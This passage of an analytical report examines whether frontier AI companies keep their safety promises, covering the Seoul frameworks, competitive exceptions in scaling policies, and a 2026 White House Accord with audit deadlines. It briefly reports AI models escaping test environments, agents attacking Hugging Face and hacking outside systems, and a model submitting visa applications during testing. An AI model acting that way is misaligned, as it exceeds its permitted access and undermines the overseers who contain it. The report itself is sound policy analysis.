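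An observer learns more from a broken promise than from a kept one. In the same example, if the observer is 80% sure that the promise is easy to keep and sees a company break it, the probability of a strong agreement falls from 50% to 21%. This assumes the observer can recognise a breach, which has been difficult with the promises companies made in Seoul.

### The Seoul frameworks

The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Four companies joined the original 16 after the Seoul summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

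Even a small AI company could afford to write a framework, so the cost of writing one can't explain this. Some signatories may have had little to write about. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. A framework could still lose a company money later if it required the company to hold back a valuable model, and a company trying to catch up with the leaders might not want to take that risk. Chinese companies also answer to a government with its own AI rules, which may matter more to them than a promise made abroad.

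Other companies were late. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would release an updated version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and Google suffered little beyond some bad publicity.

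The frameworks that companies did publish are often too vague to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. But they found that the vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. Their scores rate companies' promises rather than their conduct, which Wang and colleagues tried to measure.

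A reviewer could make a vague promise easier to check by translating it into specific controls, as auditors do in finance. For example, a promise to protect model weights might become a rule that two people must approve every transfer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) predicts that companies will find such controls easier to follow than vague requirements. But the company, or a firm it hires, would identify or design the controls, so the company could choose ones it already meets.

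### Promises that depend on rivals

The most expensive Seoul promise is to not develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep the model's risks below its own threshold. A company that stopped while its rivals continued would bear the whole cost of stopping but prevent only part of the danger. Three leading developers have therefore written exceptions into their safety policies.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and said it might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. The version in force in early 2025 had a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would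 add little to the risk. In that case, it would admit publicly that the overall risk was high and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows a similar adjustment if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind used looser wording in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

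These exceptions make it safer to promise restraint. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer gets 1 if both comply and −3 if it complies alone, so it must be more than 75% confident that its rival will comply. If the agreement runs for ten periods and the developer may stop once it sees a breach, it gains 10 in total if its rival is reliable and loses 3 if not. It then needs to be only 23% confident (3/13) to begin. If it takes four periods to notice a breach, it could lose 12 and would need to be 55% confident.

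But each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find them inadequate. OpenAI's condition sets no fixed minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully might prevent this, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met. Lowering safeguards is also a poor way to discipline the rival, because everyone shares the added risk.

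### Why companies retreat

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

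Competitive pressure explains much of this change. A pause hurts a developer most when its rivals are close behind, and the new policy no longer requires one in that situation. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

Anthropic gave other reasons that also fit the change. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a strict rule might have halted training on ambiguous evidence. Protecting models against the most capable governments might be impossible for any company without state help. Anthropic had also hoped that its example would lead to regulation, but the political climate had turned against regulation. It kept the less burdensome duties, such as reporting, and gave up the most burdensome one. We would expect this if the burden were decisive, but a duty that was impossible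 to meet would also look very burdensome.

An earlier change shows how a company can avoid breaking a promise by narrowing it first. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that its policy required them. Eight days earlier, it had revised the policy so that the corresponding security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have thought the original standard was broader than it had intended, or found it too hard to meet. Either way, a study that compared its conduct only with the policy in force when it applied the safeguards would have missed the change.

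OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team more clearly competed with the company's other uses for its chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

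Even here, cost may not fully explain what happened. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and the conflict may have weakened the team's position. But other parts of OpenAI could also use the computing power, and nobody outside the company could check how much the team received. Competing developers who shared a pool of computing power would be similarly tempted to keep it for their own uses unless they could all see the records of how it was allocated.

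### Exchanges between rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Each relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the other could complete the tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

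Both companies benefited, because outsiders may notice problems that a developer's own staff miss. The main burdens were staff time and some embarrassment. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so unflattering findings about its older models were less likely to drive away customers.

A commercial dispute put some strain on the exchange when, at about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid using the model to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. This suggests that rivals can protect a safety exchange that requires little of either side from their other disputes, although a single pilot can't show whether they would continue it for years.

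In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Warning others about an outside attacker does a member almost no harm, but disclosing a flaw in its own model may help competitors or damage its reputation.

Exclusion could be an effective penalty here, because members can withhold warnings from a company that sends none. Suppose each of six members finds one flaw in its own model per period. Reporting the flaw lowers the member's payoff by 2 and raises each other member's by 3. A member that reports its flaws gains 15 − 2 = 13 per period, while one that hides them gains 15 until the others find out and exclude it for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least about 1.7% per period. The others lose nothing by excluding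 the offender, since it wasn't sending them any warnings.

This makes information-sharing easier to sustain than a pause, whose benefits also reach companies that don't take part. The calculation fails if reporting a flaw would embarrass a company far more than usual. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the exchange works. Wang and colleagues gave seven companies a point for belonging to a group that shares information on risks, mostly because they were members of the forum. Membership doesn't show how many warnings a company has sent.

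### Pauses and pacing in 2026

Developers gave up more in the 2026 pauses than in these exchanges, but no agreement required the pauses. OpenAI had a strong private reason to pause part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, because another escape could have brought more lawsuits and driven away customers. The pause is so only weak evidence that OpenAI would give up as much to benefit others.

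Anthropic's six-week delay in November is harder to explain that way. It came nine months after the company weakened its commitment to pause, and its written policy may not have required it to wait with rivals so close behind. The company may have been responding to its own safety incidents or trying to persuade others to follow.

OpenAI also put off its stock market listing. Altman said in September that it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company without public shareholders may find it easier to delay a product. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so postponing the listing probably didn't leave it short of money.

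The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 can't show whether companies keep their promises, because employees signed it and their employers took on no obligation. But the letter may have made it easier for Amodei to call for a slowdown in September, since he could expect support among his rivals' staff as well as his own.

After Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators, the part of the proposals that each could carry out alone. By the start of December, the leading developers had not announced a common schedule for slowing down.

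The companies kept their promise to use outside evaluators but avoided a joint delay. Cost could explain this, since outside evaluators cost far less than a delay. But antitrust law would produce the same pattern, because only the delay requires an agreement among rivals. If the government granted an antitrust waiver and the companies still agreed on nothing, cost would become the more likely explanation.

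### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. First, a company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and prevent them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an external auditor should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

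The signatories had their own strong reasons to adopt the first layer. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and further incidents could bring lawsuits or stricter laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but wanted companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

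The fourth layer could matter more than the second. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if executives ignore it, but under the accord it would also report to the board committee. How independent that committee can be will vary by company. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

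Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Two companies could therefore hire auditors of very different quality and both comply. The burden is also uneven, because Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and controls on its models affect only a small part of its business, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the models that an auditor might criticise.

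Government involvement increased in October. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reports that the task force's first action was a directive on security incidents, issued after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. On 15 October, the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

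### The first deadlines

The original accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some. According to Reuters, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that they must also draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by then. By 31 January 2027, they must set minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

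A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) suggests that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. In September, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, but from January it will have missed a deadline, though it would face no penalty under the accord. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December but have no deadline for completing an audit.

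Some signatories had done much of this work before they accepted the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, already had outside evaluators. If those arrangements satisfy the accord, both companies could meet the auditor requirement with little extra work. A company without an outside evaluator would have had four weeks to find an auditor, agree on terms and decide which secrets to reveal.

The new terms address some of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. Wang's team recommended precise promises that suit each company's business and that the public can verify. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds or what the board committee decides. According to Faisal, the companies and officials also haven't defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. A company could therefore choose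 areas where its models already do well.

As of early December, neither deadline had arrived, and the companies had only agreed to the dates. Hiring an auditor on time would be a modest achievement for companies of this size. A better test would come if an auditor found a fault just before a major launch, and the company had to choose between delaying for several weeks and going ahead with a release that its own board committee had been warned about. The accord leaves that choice to the company, and its rivals have not promised to wait while it fixes the fault.
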